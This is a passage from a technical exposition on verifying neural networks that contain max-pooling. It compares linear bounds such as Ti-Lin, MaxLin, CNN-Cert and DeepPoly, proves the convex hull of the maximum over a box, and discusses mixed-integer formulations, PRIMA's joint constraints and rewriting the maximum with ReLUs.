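Given any other sound upper plane for the same box, let $t$ be its minimum over the box. Then $U_t$ lies on or below that plane everywhere in the box, so a verifier can use $U_t$ instead without loosening any bound. The proof is in the next section, on the convex hull.

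For non-negative inputs, for instance, the sum $x_1+x_2+x_3$ is a sound upper plane. In the example, its minimum is 1, and $U_1$ simplifies to $0.8x_1+x_2+0.5x_3$, which never exceeds the sum.

The test also applies to tools with their own pooling planes, such as the verifier Debona. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose new linear bounds on the maximum as part of their framework CNN-Abs. CNN-Abs removes connections from a convolutional network, verifies the smaller network, and restores connections if the smaller network yields a false counterexample. Tighter pooling bounds help because they reduce the number of cases the underlying verifier, Marabou, has to check.

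Ostrovsky and colleagues describe their bounds as an improvement on the state of the art. No plane computed from the input intervals alone improves on the whole family, so for such a plane the claim can only mean an improvement on some earlier choice of $t$. They also report that CNN-Abs reduced Marabou's running time by 15.7% on average, but that figure is for the whole framework, so we can infer little from it about the pooling bound.

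### Why Ti-Lin and MaxLin tie

The neuron-wise tightest upper plane is the one with the lowest centre value. At the midpoint of the box every $r_i$ is $\frac12$, so the centre value of a threshold bound is

$$C(t)=t+\tfrac12\sum_{i:\,u_i>t}(u_i-t).$$

If $k$ inputs can exceed $t$, a small increase in $t$ changes $C$ at the rate $1-k/2$. Between $u_{(2)}$ and $u_{(1)}$ only one input can exceed $t$, so $C$ rises. Between $u_{(3)}$ and $u_{(2)}$ there are two, and $C$ stays constant. Below $u_{(3)}$ there are at least three, so $C$ falls as $t$ rises. If no input dominates, every $t$ from $\max(L,u_{(3)})$ to $u_{(2)}$ therefore gives the lowest centre value in the family,

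$$C=\frac{u_{(1)}+u_{(2)}}{2}.$$

Ti-Lin's threshold is the lower end of this range and MaxLin's is the upper end. In the example, the range runs from 2 to 3, and every threshold in it gives a plane with centre value 4.

It remains to show that no sound plane outside the family has a lower centre value. Xiao and colleagues prove this for Ti-Lin with two opposite corners of the box. At corner $a$, the input with the second-largest upper end is at its upper end and all the others are at their lower ends. At corner $b$, every input is at its other end. The maximum is $u_{(2)}$ at $a$ and $u_{(1)}$ at $b$, and the midpoint between the two corners is the midpoint $m$ of the box. Since any sound upper plane $V$ is linear,

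$$V(m)=\tfrac12\big(V(a)+V(b)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(u_{(2)}+u_{(1)}\big).$$

In the example, the corners $(0,3,0)$ and $(5,1,2)$ have maxima 3 and 5, so every sound upper plane is at least 4 at their midpoint $(2.5,2,1)$. This is about 1 above the maximum's average over the box, and no single sound plane can close that gap.

By the same proof, a plane reaches the lowest possible centre value if and only if it equals the maximum at both corners. Every threshold bound in the range does, so these bounds tie. DeepPoly's constant is 5 at $(0,3,0)$, where the maximum is 3, and the plane with $t=1$ is 6 at $(5,1,2)$, where the maximum is 5, so neither reaches the lowest centre value.

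MaxLin is also neuron-wise tightest, because by Xiao and colleagues' own definition it encloses the same volume as Ti-Lin for a single pooling operation. They describe Ti-Lin as tightest neuron-wise and MaxLin as tightest block-wise, that is, when the preceding activation is taken into account. They cite neuron-wise tightness to explain why Ti-Lin does better than MaxLin in some experiments, but that explanation cannot be right as it stands, because both rules have this property. The differences must come from how each plane interacts with the layers around it.

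The upper planes and the lower planes from the previous section enclose a volume. The box of the three remaining inputs has volume $5\cdot2\cdot2=20$. DeepPoly's 2019 rule encloses a volume of $20\cdot(5-2)=60$, CNN-Cert's encloses 40, and Ti-Lin's and MaxLin's each enclose 30.

When two inputs remain, CNN-Cert's upper plane is tightest whenever $\gamma$ lies in the range, but this does not hold in general for larger windows. Suppose $n$ inputs all have the interval $[0,1]$. The formula for $\gamma_0$ gives $\gamma=1-1/n$, so the plane's value at the centre of the box is $\frac32-\frac1n$. DeepPoly's constant bound of 1 is also sound, and for $n>2$ it is lower at the centre and encloses less volume. The difference at the centre is 0.25 with four inputs and 0.48 with 64, as in a PointNet that takes 64 points.

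DeepPoly's constant, on the other hand, is never better than MaxLin's plane. For $t\ge u_{(2)}$ the threshold bound has at most one term, so

$$U_t=(1-r_i)\,t+r_i\,u_{(1)},$$

where $x_i$ is the input with the largest upper end. This expression cannot decrease when $t$ increases, at any point of the box, so $t=u_{(2)}$ is the best choice in this part of the family. At $x_1=0$ in the example, MaxLin's plane is 3 and the constant is 5. The two coincide if the two largest upper ends are equal, as they are in the toy network.

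Xiao and colleagues designed MaxLin to make the plane's largest value as small as possible, rather than to minimise volume. No sound plane can have a maximum below $u_{(1)}$, and the threshold bounds with $t\ge u_{(2)}$ are the only ones that reach this minimum. Among these bounds, MaxLin's choice of $t=u_{(2)}$ alone has the lowest centre value, provided that no input dominates.

### Choosing within the tied range

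For two thresholds $s<t$ in the tied range, the planes differ by

$$U_t-U_s=(t-s)\,(1-r_i-r_j),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the inputs with the two largest upper ends. Ti-Lin's plane is therefore lower where these two inputs are both low in their intervals, and MaxLin's is lower where both are high. Each is the lower one on half of the box.

Which half matters depends on how the later layers use the pooled value $p$. The table shows upper bounds on three expressions in $p$ and the inputs of the example window.

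| Expression | $t=1$ | $t=2$ (Ti-Lin) | $t=2.5$ | $t=3$ (MaxLin) | $t=5$ (DeepPoly) | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p-\frac12x_1$ | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| $p-\frac12x_1-\frac12x_2$ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| $p-x_1-x_2-x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

MaxLin's plane is exact for the first expression and Ti-Lin's is exact for the second, while a plane with a threshold halfway between theirs is exact for both. The third expression is largest when all the inputs are at their lower ends, so the best threshold is $t=L=1$, which lies outside the tied range and gives a higher centre value. Choosing a plane by volume is reasonable if nothing is known about the later layers, but it can give the wrong plane for a particular expression.

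For every expression $p-c\cdot x$ over a single window, some threshold gives the exact maximum. Let $M$ be the true maximum of the expression. Then $p\le M+c\cdot x$ everywhere in the box, so $M+c\cdot x$ is a sound upper plane. By the test above, some threshold bound $U_t$ lies on or below this plane, so $p-c\cdot x\le U_t-c\cdot x\le M$. The threshold is the minimum of $M+c\cdot x$ over the box. For the second expression, this is the minimum of $2+\frac12x_1+\frac12x_2$, which is 2.5.

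The argument does not tell the verifier what $t$ is, because it uses the unknown $M$. The verifier can search for it, however, as it did for the weights of the lower plane. The derivative of $U_t$ with respect to $t$ is

$$1-\sum_{i:\,u_i>t}r_i,$$

evaluated at the currently worst point of the box. Take the first expression and start from $t=2$. The worst point has $x_1=5$ and $x_2=3$, so both positions are 1 and the derivative is $-1$. Raising $t$ to 2.5 lowers the bound from 3.5 to 3, after which nothing more is to be gained.

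For a single window, this search cannot end in a poor local optimum, because $U_t$ is convex in $t$ at each fixed $x$ and the maximum of convex functions is convex. As with the weights, this is not guaranteed for a deep network, but every $t\ge L$ still gives a sound bound. The verifier need not search above the larger of $u_{(2)}$ and $L$.

Optimisation takes time, however. Xiao and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN ran more slowly than the same verifier with Ti-Lin's fixed planes because it adjusts its pooling bounds during propagation.

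The choice of $t$ also affects whether the plane stays within the stored interval for $p$. MaxLin's upper plane never exceeds $u_{(1)}$, but Ti-Lin's reaches 6 in the example, where $p$ is at most 5. A verifier that uses Ti-Lin's plane should therefore also keep the interval, as it should with the lower plane.

### A procedure for picking $t$

A verifier can choose the upper plane in three steps.

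1. Go through the window once to find $L$ and the three largest upper ends.
2. Set $t=\max(L,u_{(2)})$ for MaxLin's plane or $t=\max(L,u_{(3)})$ for Ti-Lin's, and compute $U_t$. If an input dominates, both formulas return that input, so the program needs no special case.
3. If there is time for further runs, bound the final expression once with each choice and keep the smaller result, or optimise $t$ between $L$ and $\max(L,u_{(2)})$.

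If the verifier can use only one fixed plane, the plane given by $t=\max(L,u_{(2)})$ is a sensible default for a single pooling operation. It encloses the smallest possible volume, never exceeds the constant, and has at most one non-zero slope. Whether it remains the better choice inside a network depends on the preceding activation and how tightly the verifier bounds that activation, which a later section discusses.

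The first two steps take time proportional to the number of inputs. Xiao and colleagues give the running time for one window as $O(n\log3)$, which is also linear because $\log3$ is a constant. The whole window does not need to be sorted, even for a PointNet with many points. The third step requires another back-substitution per trial.

In practice the choice between these formulas hardly affects the running time. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 colour images in 200 classes, Xiao and colleagues measured average times of 184.9 minutes for CNN-Cert's pooling bounds, 184.0 for Ti-Lin's and 185.8 for MaxLin's.

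Searching for a plane without such a formula can be much slower. 3DCertify, a DeepPoly-based verifier for point-cloud networks, generates candidate upper planes for each window and evaluates them all to find the best. On a PointNet with 64 input points, it took an average of 174.9 seconds, compared with 32.8 for Ti-Lin and 29.3 for DeepPoly's original bounds (Xiao and colleagues).

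## Computing the convex hull of the maximum

Back-substitution uses one upper and one lower plane per window, but a linear-programming solver can use any number. The best set of planes for one window describes the convex hull of the graph of the maximum, the smallest convex set that contains every point $(x,\max_i x_i)$ with $x$ in the box. Apart from the sides of the box, this hull has at most $n$ lower and $n$ upper planes.

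The lower side needs little proof. The maximum is a convex function, so the points on or above its graph already form a convex set, and the $n$ inequalities $p\ge x_i$ describe that set exactly. The upper side is the lowest of a few threshold bounds:

$$\hat p(x)=\min_{t\in T}U_t(x),\qquad T=\{L\}\cup\{u_{(i)}:\ i\ge2,\ u_{(i)}>L\}.$$

In the example window $T=\{1,2,3\}$, so the upper side is

$$\min\Big(3+\tfrac25x_1,\;\;2+\tfrac35x_1+\tfrac12(x_2-1),\;\;1+\tfrac45x_1+(x_2-1)+\tfrac12x_3\Big).$$

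### Proof by assigning probability to corners

Every point of the hull above $x$ is an average of points on the graph whose inputs average to $x$. To find the highest such average, we need to consider only corners of the box, because replacing any other point by a mixture of corners with the same mean never lowers the average of a convex function. The upper side at $x$ is therefore the value of a linear program that assigns a probability $\pi_c$ to each corner $c$:

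$$\max_{\pi\ge0}\;\sum_c\pi_c\max_i c_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_c\pi_c\,c=x,\quad\sum_c\pi_c=1.$$

The dual of this program is

$$\min_{a,b}\;a\cdot x+b\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\cdot c+b\ge\max_i c_i\ \text{ for every corner } c.$$

The pairs $(a,b)$ that satisfy the constraints are exactly the sound upper planes, and the dual minimizes their value at $x$. Every assignment of probabilities gives an average no greater than the value of every sound plane at $x$. So if an assignment and a threshold bound have the same value at $x$, both are optimal.

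At a corner, the maximum is the largest upper end among the inputs that are at their upper ends, or $L$ if none of these exceeds $L$. The inputs average to $x$ if and only if each input $i$ is at its upper end with probability $r_i$, the position of $x_i$ within its interval. When two inputs are at their upper ends together, the smaller one does not affect the maximum, so the best assignment avoids such overlaps where possible.

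Sort the inputs by upper end, and let $r_{(i)}$ be the position of the input with the $i$-th largest. Give the first input a share $r_{(1)}$ of the probability, the second a separate share $r_{(2)}$, and so on until the shares fill the whole probability of 1. Whatever is left over must overlap with corners where an input with at least as large an upper end is already up, and it does not change the maximum there. If the total reaches 1 at the $m$-th input, the average is

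$$\sum_{i<m}r_{(i)}u_{(i)}+\Big(1-\sum_{i<m}r_{(i)}\Big)u_{(m)}=u_{(m)}+\sum_{i<m}(u_{(i)}-u_{(m)})\,r_{(i)}=U_{u_{(m)}}(x).$$

If the shares of all inputs with $u_i>L$ add up to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to corners where the maximum is $L$, and the same calculation gives $U_L(x)$. In both cases the average equals a threshold bound. Threshold bounds are sound, so the formula for $\hat p$ holds. The threshold $u_{(1)}$ can only arise when $r_{(1)}=1$. In that case the plane with the next threshold has the same value, so $T$ does not need to contain $u_{(1)}$.

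At the point $(1.5,\,1.8,\,1)$ in the example window, the positions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the running total reaches 1 at $x_3$. Of the 0.5 probability for $x_3$, 0.3 is not shared and 0.2 is shared with $x_1$.

| Corner | Probability | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $(5,1,2)$ | 0.2 | 5 |
| $(5,1,0)$ | 0.1 | 5 |
| $(0,3,0)$ | 0.4 | 3 |
| $(0,1,2)$ | 0.3 | 2 |

These corners average to $(1.5,1.8,1)$ and their maxima average to 3.3. At this point the three planes have the values $U_1=3.5$, $U_2=3.3$ and $U_3=3.6$, and the lowest matches the 3.3 from the assignment. The maximum is 1.8 there, so even the exact hull can lie far above the function.

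For a box in which every interval is $[0,1]$, the list is $T=\{0,1\}$ and the upper side is

$$\min(1,\;x_1+\dots+x_n).$$

Two upper planes are enough to describe the hull for this box, whatever the number of inputs. CNN-Cert's plane for this box has $t=1-1/n$ and equals $1-\frac1n+\frac1n\sum_ix_i$. This is a weighted average of the two hull planes, so it never lies below both, and adding it to them does not tighten the relaxation. Any threshold between two neighbouring members of $T$ likewise gives a weighted average of the planes at those two members, because $U_t$ is linear in $t$ there. MaxLin and Ti-Lin always take their thresholds from $T$, so their planes are among those of the hull.

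We can also calculate how much the complete set of planes tightens the relaxation. In the assignment above, the maximum exceeds any $t\ge L$ with probability $\min(1,\sum_{u_i>t}r_i)$. Adding up these probabilities over $t$ gives, for the example window,

$$\hat p=1+\min(1,r_1+r_2+r_3)+\min(1,r_1+r_2)+2r_1.$$

Over the box, the four terms average $1$, $\frac{23}{24}$, $\frac56$ and $1$, so the upper bound averages about 3.79, compared with 4 for the best single upper plane. The three inequalities $p\ge x_i$ together give the maximum itself, which averages 2.95, compared with 2.5 for the best single lower plane. The enclosed volume falls from 30 to about 16.9, and about two thirds of the reduction comes from the lower side.

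### One threshold for a whole plane

The threshold in the last proof depends on the point $x$. The test in the previous section requires a stronger result, that for any sound upper plane $V$ whose minimum over the box is $t$, the single plane $U_t$ lies on or below $V$ at every point.

Write $V$ in terms of the positions, with a slope $s_i$ for each $r_i$. Since $V$ is never below the maximum, $t\ge L$. The plane reaches its minimum $t$ at the corner where inputs with negative slopes are at their upper ends and all the others at their lower ends. Consider an input with $u_i>t$. Its slope can't be negative, because $x_i$ would then equal $u_i$ at that corner and exceed $V=t$. If we now raise this input alone to its upper end, $V$ becomes $t+s_i$, and soundness requires $t+s_i\ge u_i$. Hence $s_i\ge u_i-t$, and

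$$V=t+\sum_{s_i\ge0}s_ir_i+\sum_{s_i<0}|s_i|(1-r_i)\;\ge\;t+\sum_{u_i>t}(u_i-t)\,r_i=U_t.$$

### Inputs that share earlier neurons

Everything so far treats the inputs as independent. In the toy network that pools $z_1=a+b$ and $z_2=a-b$, the upper side of the box hull is

$$\min(2,\;2+z_1+z_2)=\min(2,\;2+2a).$$

The maximum never exceeds $a+1$ (see the first section), and $a+1$ is the lowest concave upper bound. The upper surface of the box hull exceeds this bound by $1-|a|$, which is largest at $a=0$. If the next layer subtracts $a$ from the pooled value, a solver that uses every plane of the box hull proves an upper bound of 2, while the true maximum of the difference is 1.

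To avoid this loss, the verifier has to describe the maximum in terms of the neurons before the convolution. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) solve this problem in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* for the maximum of any number of affine functions (linear functions plus constants). Let the earlier neurons be $v_1,\dots,v_m$ with $v_j\in[\alpha_j,\beta_j]$, and let the inputs of the window be $x_i=\sum_jw_{ij}v_j+b_i$.

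Mixed-integer programming is linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a pooling window, one introduces a variable $\delta_i$ for each input, which is 1 if $x_i$ supplies the maximum and 0 otherwise, so the $\delta_i$ sum to 1. The linear relaxation permits fractions. One can read $\delta_i$ as the probability that $x_i$ supplies the maximum, and split each $v_j$ into parts $v_j^i$ that belong to these cases:

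$$p\le\sum_i\Big(\sum_jw_{ij}v_j^i+b_i\delta_i\Big),\qquad v_j=\sum_iv_j^i,\qquad\alpha_j\delta_i\le v_j^i\le\beta_j\delta_i.$$

For fixed $\delta$, the best split can be found for each earlier neuron separately. The part of $v_j$ above its lower end should go first to the input with the largest weight on $v_j$, then to the next, until nothing is left. This is the same greedy idea as the assignment of probability to corners. By duality, Anderson and colleagues then eliminate the parts $v_j^i$. For each way of choosing one window input $I(j)$ for every earlier neuron $j$, they obtain the inequality

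$$p\le\sum_j\Big(w_{I(j)j}\,v_j+\sum_i\max\big\{(w_{ij}-w_{I(j)j})\alpha_j,\;(w_{ij}-w_{I(j)j})\beta_j\big\}\,\delta_i\Big)+\sum_ib_i\delta_i.$$

These inequalities are valid. If $\delta_k=1$, neuron $j$ contributes $w_{I(j)j}v_j$ plus the largest possible value of $(w_{kj}-w_{I(j)j})v_j$, and this sum is at least $w_{kj}v_j$. The right-hand side is therefore at least $x_k$, which equals the maximum in this case.

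In the toy network, $a$ has the same weight in both inputs, so only the choice for $b$ matters. The two inequalities are

$$p\le(a+b)+2\delta_2,\qquad p\le(a-b)+2\delta_1.$$

Adding the inequalities and using $\delta_1+\delta_2=1$ gives $p\le a+1$, which is the exact upper side. The coefficient 2 is the largest value of $z_2-z_1=-2b$. A looser formulation by Tjeng and colleagues, which Anderson and colleagues use for comparison, bounds the two inputs separately and gets a coefficient of $2-(-2)=4$, so adding its inequalities gives only $p\le a+2$.

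If the earlier neurons are the window inputs themselves, the inequalities reduce to

$$p\le\sum_i\min\big(x_i-l_i(1-\delta_i),\;u_i\delta_i\big).$$

The right-hand side grows at the rate $u_i$ as $\delta_i$ rises to $r_i$, and at the rate $l_i$ after that. To maximise it, we give each input its share $r_i$ in decreasing order of upper ends and any remainder to the input with lower end $L$, which reproduces $\hat p$. For independent inputs, however, the planes $U_t$ give a much shorter description, with at most $n$ upper planes and no extra variables, while the general formula yields $2^n$ different inequalities.

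The result also applies to the many networks that place a ReLU layer between the convolution and the pooling, although the window inputs are then not affine functions of the earlier neurons. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so the pooled value is $\max(0,x_1,\dots,x_n)$, where the $x_i$ are the values before the ReLU. The verifier only has to add the constant 0 to the list of functions.

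The description is exact for one window if the earlier neurons vary independently, as pixels do when each may change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others. In deeper layers, the $v_j$ also depend on one another, and the hull over their intervals ignores those dependencies. The description is therefore not exact for the whole network, but it accounts for one more layer of dependencies than the box hull does.

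### Sharp and ideal formulations

Anderson and colleagues call a formulation sharp if its linear relaxation, once the extra variables are projected out, is exactly the convex hull of the graph. They show that sharpness can fail for a ReLU applied to $v_1+v_2-1.5$, with both $v_1$ and $v_2$ in $[0,1]$. The usual chord allows an output of 0.25 at $(1,0)$. But the inequality $p\le0.5v_2$ is valid at every corner, so the only output in the hull at that point is 0. The chord is exact when the ReLU is treated as a function of its input alone, but it ignores how that input depends on $v_1$ and $v_2$.

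A formulation is ideal if the $\delta_i$ are whole numbers at every corner of the relaxation. A solver that optimises a linear expression over a single neuron then finds a whole-number solution without branching. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but not every sharp formulation is ideal. The inequalities for the maximum of affine functions are always sharp, and Anderson and colleagues prove them ideal for two functions, a case that includes the ReLU. The inequalities also remain sharp when the solver fixes some of the $\delta_i$ to 0 or 1. This is useful in branch and bound, where the solver may, for example, consider the case in which $x_3$ is not the largest input. None of these guarantees extends automatically from single neurons to a whole network.

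With $n$ functions of $m$ neurons, there are up to $n^m$ inequalities. A 2×2 window behind a 3×3 filter with one input channel depends on 16 pixels, so there are $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, choices of $I$. Many of these give the same inequality because most pixels have zero weight in some of the window's inputs. Each of the 4 corner pixels has at most 2 distinct weights, each of the 8 edge pixels at most 3, and each of the 4 inner pixels at most 4. That still leaves up to $2^4\cdot3^8\cdot4^4$, or about 27 million, different inequalities for one window.

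The solver does not need to include every inequality. It starts with the $n$ inequalities that choose the same input for every neuron, solves the relaxation, and looks for an inequality that the solution violates. The right-hand side is a sum over the earlier neurons, so the solver can find the most violated inequality by choosing, for each neuron $j$, the input $I(j)$ that makes its term smallest. This takes time proportional to $nm$ if the weights on each neuron are already sorted. The solver then adds that inequality and solves the relaxation again.

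In an earlier version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues also tighten the $n$ starting inequalities by computing each coefficient only over the region where the corresponding input is the largest. This requires one small linear program per ordered pair of inputs, or 12 for a 2×2 window and 72 for a 3×3 window.

The published solve times are for ReLU networks with strided convolutions and no pooling. Anderson and colleagues verified 100 cases on a small digit classifier with $\varepsilon=0.1$, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a single thread with a 30-minute limit per case. The times below are shifted geometric means.

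| Formulation | Standard training | Training that favours sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Basic inequalities, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Basic inequalities plus violated ones | 174 s | 9 s |
| Separate copies of the earlier neurons | 890 s | 1,120 s |

The formulation in the last row keeps the parts $v_j^i$ as variables. It is also ideal, so its relaxation is equally tight, but the number of variables grows quickly and the solver was slower. Sparse training helped mainly because it made 73% of the ReLUs stable, compared with 28% after standard training. For the maximum of four inputs, the inequalities are sharp but may not be ideal, so we cannot assume that the sevenfold speed-up carries over to pooling.

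### Listing the planes by double description

The double description method stores a polyhedron both as a list of vertices and as a list of linear inequalities. Both are useful because the convex hull of two polyhedra is computed by merging their vertex lists, and their intersection by merging their inequality lists (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021, *PRIMA*). Converting one list into the other is the slow step, and it is NP-hard in general.

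For a pooling window, a program can list each corner of the input region with its maximum and convert these points into inequalities. The eight corners of the example window would give $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ as the upper planes. According to Xiao and colleagues, 3DCertify uses this method to tighten its pooling bounds, then picks one of the candidate planes for each window.

Over a box, the conversion is unnecessary because the upper planes are the $U_t$ with $t\in T$, and sorting the upper ends produces the same list. The difference is large for PointNet, where a window with 64 inputs has $2^{64}$ corners. No program can enumerate that many, so one that relies on double description must split the window into smaller groups. The planes are also no better than those of the fixed rules. When planes are selected by volume, the best one in the list ties with MaxLin's and Ti-Lin's. Xiao and colleagues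 call 3DCertify's approximation loose and time-consuming, and report that MaxLin ran up to 5.13 times faster.

Double description becomes useful when the region is not a box. In the toy network, the reachable pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ form a diamond with corners $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(-2,0)$, where the maxima are 2, 2, 0 and 0. All four points lie on the plane

$$p=1+\tfrac12(z_1+z_2),$$

so the conversion returns just this upper plane, which equals $a+1$. The lower planes are still $z_1$ and $z_2$. With the two sides where $a=1$ and $a=-1$, they complete a triangular prism with six vertices. The hull over the full box, by contrast, is a tetrahedron that contains the prism.

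### Joint constraints over several neurons

A relaxation can lose precision even if it describes every neuron exactly, because two neurons may not be able to reach their extremes together. In the ReLU version of the toy network, $h_1=\max(0,a+b)$ and $h_2=\max(0,a-b)$. The sum $h_1+h_2$ is convex in $a$ and $b$. It equals 2 at both corners with $a=1$ and 0 at both corners with $a=-1$, so $h_1+h_2\le a+1$ everywhere. No set of constraints on the separate neurons implies this inequality.

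| Constraints | Bound on $h_1+h_2$ | Bound on $h_1+h_2-a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each ReLU as a function of its own input | 3 | 2 |
| Each ReLU as a function of $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 2 |
| Both ReLUs together | 2 | 1 |
| True maximum | 2 | 1 |

The second row uses the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues, which here are $h_1\le\min(1+a,1+b)$ and $h_2\le\min(1+a,1-b)$. They are exact for the sum but not when the next layer also subtracts $a$.

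PRIMA computes joint constraints for small groups of neurons, typically three to five. A layer with 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, so Müller and colleagues divide the layer into sets and select overlapping groups within each set. For each group of $k$ neurons, they enclose the possible inputs in a polyhedron with $3^k-1$ inequalities, each of which bounds a sum of the inputs with coefficients $-1$, 0 or 1. For $z_1$ and $z_2$, there are eight inequalities, and the four that bound $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ describe the diamond exactly.

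The next step splits this polyhedron into pieces on which the activation has tight or exact linear bounds. For a ReLU, the split is at zero. For a pooling window, the natural pieces are the regions in which a given input is the largest. PRIMA then computes an approximate convex hull of the pieces, using a partial version of double description that runs in polynomial time and is exact in low dimensions. The constraints may be looser than the exact hull, but they never exclude any point of it. Finally, PRIMA passes the constraints of all groups together to a linear-programming solver.

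Müller and colleagues present the framework as covering max-pooling, but the gains they state are for other activations: up to 14% more verified images for ReLU networks, 30% for Sigmoid and 34% for Tanh. They also verify an autonomous-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. None of these figures measures the benefit for pooling separately. *CAPM* (2024), which proposes a verifier for pooling networks, points out a similar gap in CROWN-IBP, whose analysis includes max-pooling but whose experiments cover only ReLU-based convolutional networks.

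Pooling also makes the groups larger. A single 2×2 window has four inputs, so the enclosing polyhedron needs $3^4-1=80$ inequalities. Three such windows have twelve inputs and would need 531,440 inequalities. A joint relaxation for pooling must therefore use smaller groups or a coarser description of their inputs. Xiao and colleagues say that multi-neuron methods can produce exponentially many constraints in the worst case and cannot verify large models within a day per input.

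Shmuel and Katz reduce the amount of computation by bounding only a few neurons jointly. Their method first bounds every neuron separately, then selects neurons using the heuristics that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split, since these are designed to find neurons with loose bounds. The verifier generates joint constraints for the selected neurons, tightens all the intervals, and may repeat the procedure. In Marabou, this solved 49% more queries than the unmodified verifier and reduced the running time by 17%. The test networks were fully connected digit classifiers without pooling. In principle, the selection method would also work for pooling windows, but the improvements may not be the same.

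### When the full hull is worth its cost

With a linear-programming solver, all the planes of the box hull are worth including, because they take little computation to generate and the verifier no longer has to choose among them. For the three expressions tabulated in the previous section, the hull gives every maximum exactly, which no single threshold does. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) presents an early verifier that combines linear programming with a solver for logical constraints and handles pooling windows directly, without ReLU encodings.

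Solving the linear programs is the slow part. A layer with 32 channels of 24×24 values has 4,608 windows of size 2×2, so the hulls add up to 36,864 inequalities. A verifier that also uses the solver to compute the intervals of all later neurons must solve two programs per neuron. The verifier is much faster if it computes the intervals by back-substitution and uses the solver only for the final difference between two class scores. PRIMA similarly gets its input regions from a fast incomplete verifier before it uses linear programming.

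Back-substitution can use only one upper and one lower plane per window. For any one final expression, a suitable threshold and set of lower weights for each window are enough to match the best bound a solver gets from the full box hull, provided that the solver keeps the same interval constraints. By duality, the solver's bound stays the same if we replace each window's upper planes by a suitable weighted average of them, and likewise for its lower planes. Let the upper average give weight $\mu_t$ to $U_t$. Since $U_t$ is convex in $t$, the plane with the single threshold $\sum_t\mu_t\,t$ lies on or below that average throughout the box, so it is at least as tight. Tuned back-substitution can approach this bound without a general solver, although its search may stop short of it.

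Tuning over the box cannot recover the correlation between inputs. For $p-a$ in the toy network, every threshold gives a bound of at least 2, as does the full box hull. The plane $1+\frac12(z_1+z_2)$ gives the exact value of 1, and back-substitution can use it because it is sound for all reachable inputs. When the inputs of a window share many earlier neurons, it is therefore better to use extra computation to find a smaller input region than to add planes over the same box. A plane computed for the smaller region is sound only within it, so the verifier must recompute the plane whenever $\varepsilon$ grows.

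## Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs

A verifier that already handles ReLUs can use some of the correlation between pooled inputs without computing a new input region. It rewrites the maximum of two inputs as

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

The maximum of two inputs equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If $x_1$ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference to $x_2$, and otherwise it adds nothing. The verifier relaxes this ReLU like any other, so it needs no separate rule for pooling.

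A window with four inputs takes three such steps:

$$m_1=\max(x_1,x_2),\qquad m_2=\max(x_3,x_4),\qquad p=\max(m_1,m_2).$$

In general, $n$ inputs need $n-1$ ReLUs. A tree of pairs like this one adds $\lceil\log_2n\rceil$ ReLU layers, while a chain that compares the running maximum with one new input at a time adds $n-1$ layers. The previous section's layer with 4,608 windows would gain 13,824 ReLUs.

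If the network format has no connections that skip a layer, the new ReLU layer must also carry $x_2$ forward. After an ordinary ReLU layer, $x_2\ge0$, so another ReLU leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the program can carry $l_2+\max(0,x_2-l_2)$, whose ReLU is also stable. Carrying $\max(0,x_2)-\max(0,-x_2)$ is correct too, but these two ReLUs may be unstable, and relaxing them loosens the bound unnecessarily.

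### Two independent inputs

Suppose both inputs have the interval $[0,1]$ and the verifier knows nothing else about them. Their difference lies in $[-1,1]$, so the chord of the ReLU gives

$$\max(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;x_2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+1).$$

The upper side of the convex hull over the same box is $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$.

| Point | Maximum | Rewritten plane | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
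| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The relaxation is loose at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ because the ReLU receives only the difference of the inputs. Across the corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the differences average to 0 and the ReLU outputs average to 0.5. The relaxation therefore permits a ReLU output of 0.5 wherever the two inputs are equal, although the true output there is 0.

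Among single planes, however, this one is neuron-wise tightest. It is the threshold bound with $t=\frac12$. When neither of two inputs dominates the other, the rewriting gives the same upper plane as CNN-Cert. Both planes have slopes that sum to 1 and are exact at the two corners where one input is at its upper end and the other at its lower end, and only one plane has these properties.

Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs does not weaken the lower bound. Adding $x_2$ to the ReLU's lower line $\lambda(x_1-x_2)$ gives $\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2$, which covers every weighted average of the two inputs as $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. DeepPoly's area rule chooses $\lambda=1$ when $x_1$ has the larger midpoint and $\lambda=0$ when $x_2$ does, so for two inputs it reproduces the lower plane of MaxLin and Ti-Lin. A verifier that tunes its ReLU slopes by gradient ascent will also tune the pooling weights,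 with no extra code.

Branch and bound carries over in the same way. It splits the problem into one case where $x_1\ge x_2$ and another where $x_1<x_2$, and the maximum is linear in both. If the verifier instead bounds the maximum directly with a plane, splitting the network's other ReLUs only narrows the intervals from which it computes that plane.

### What back-substitution gains

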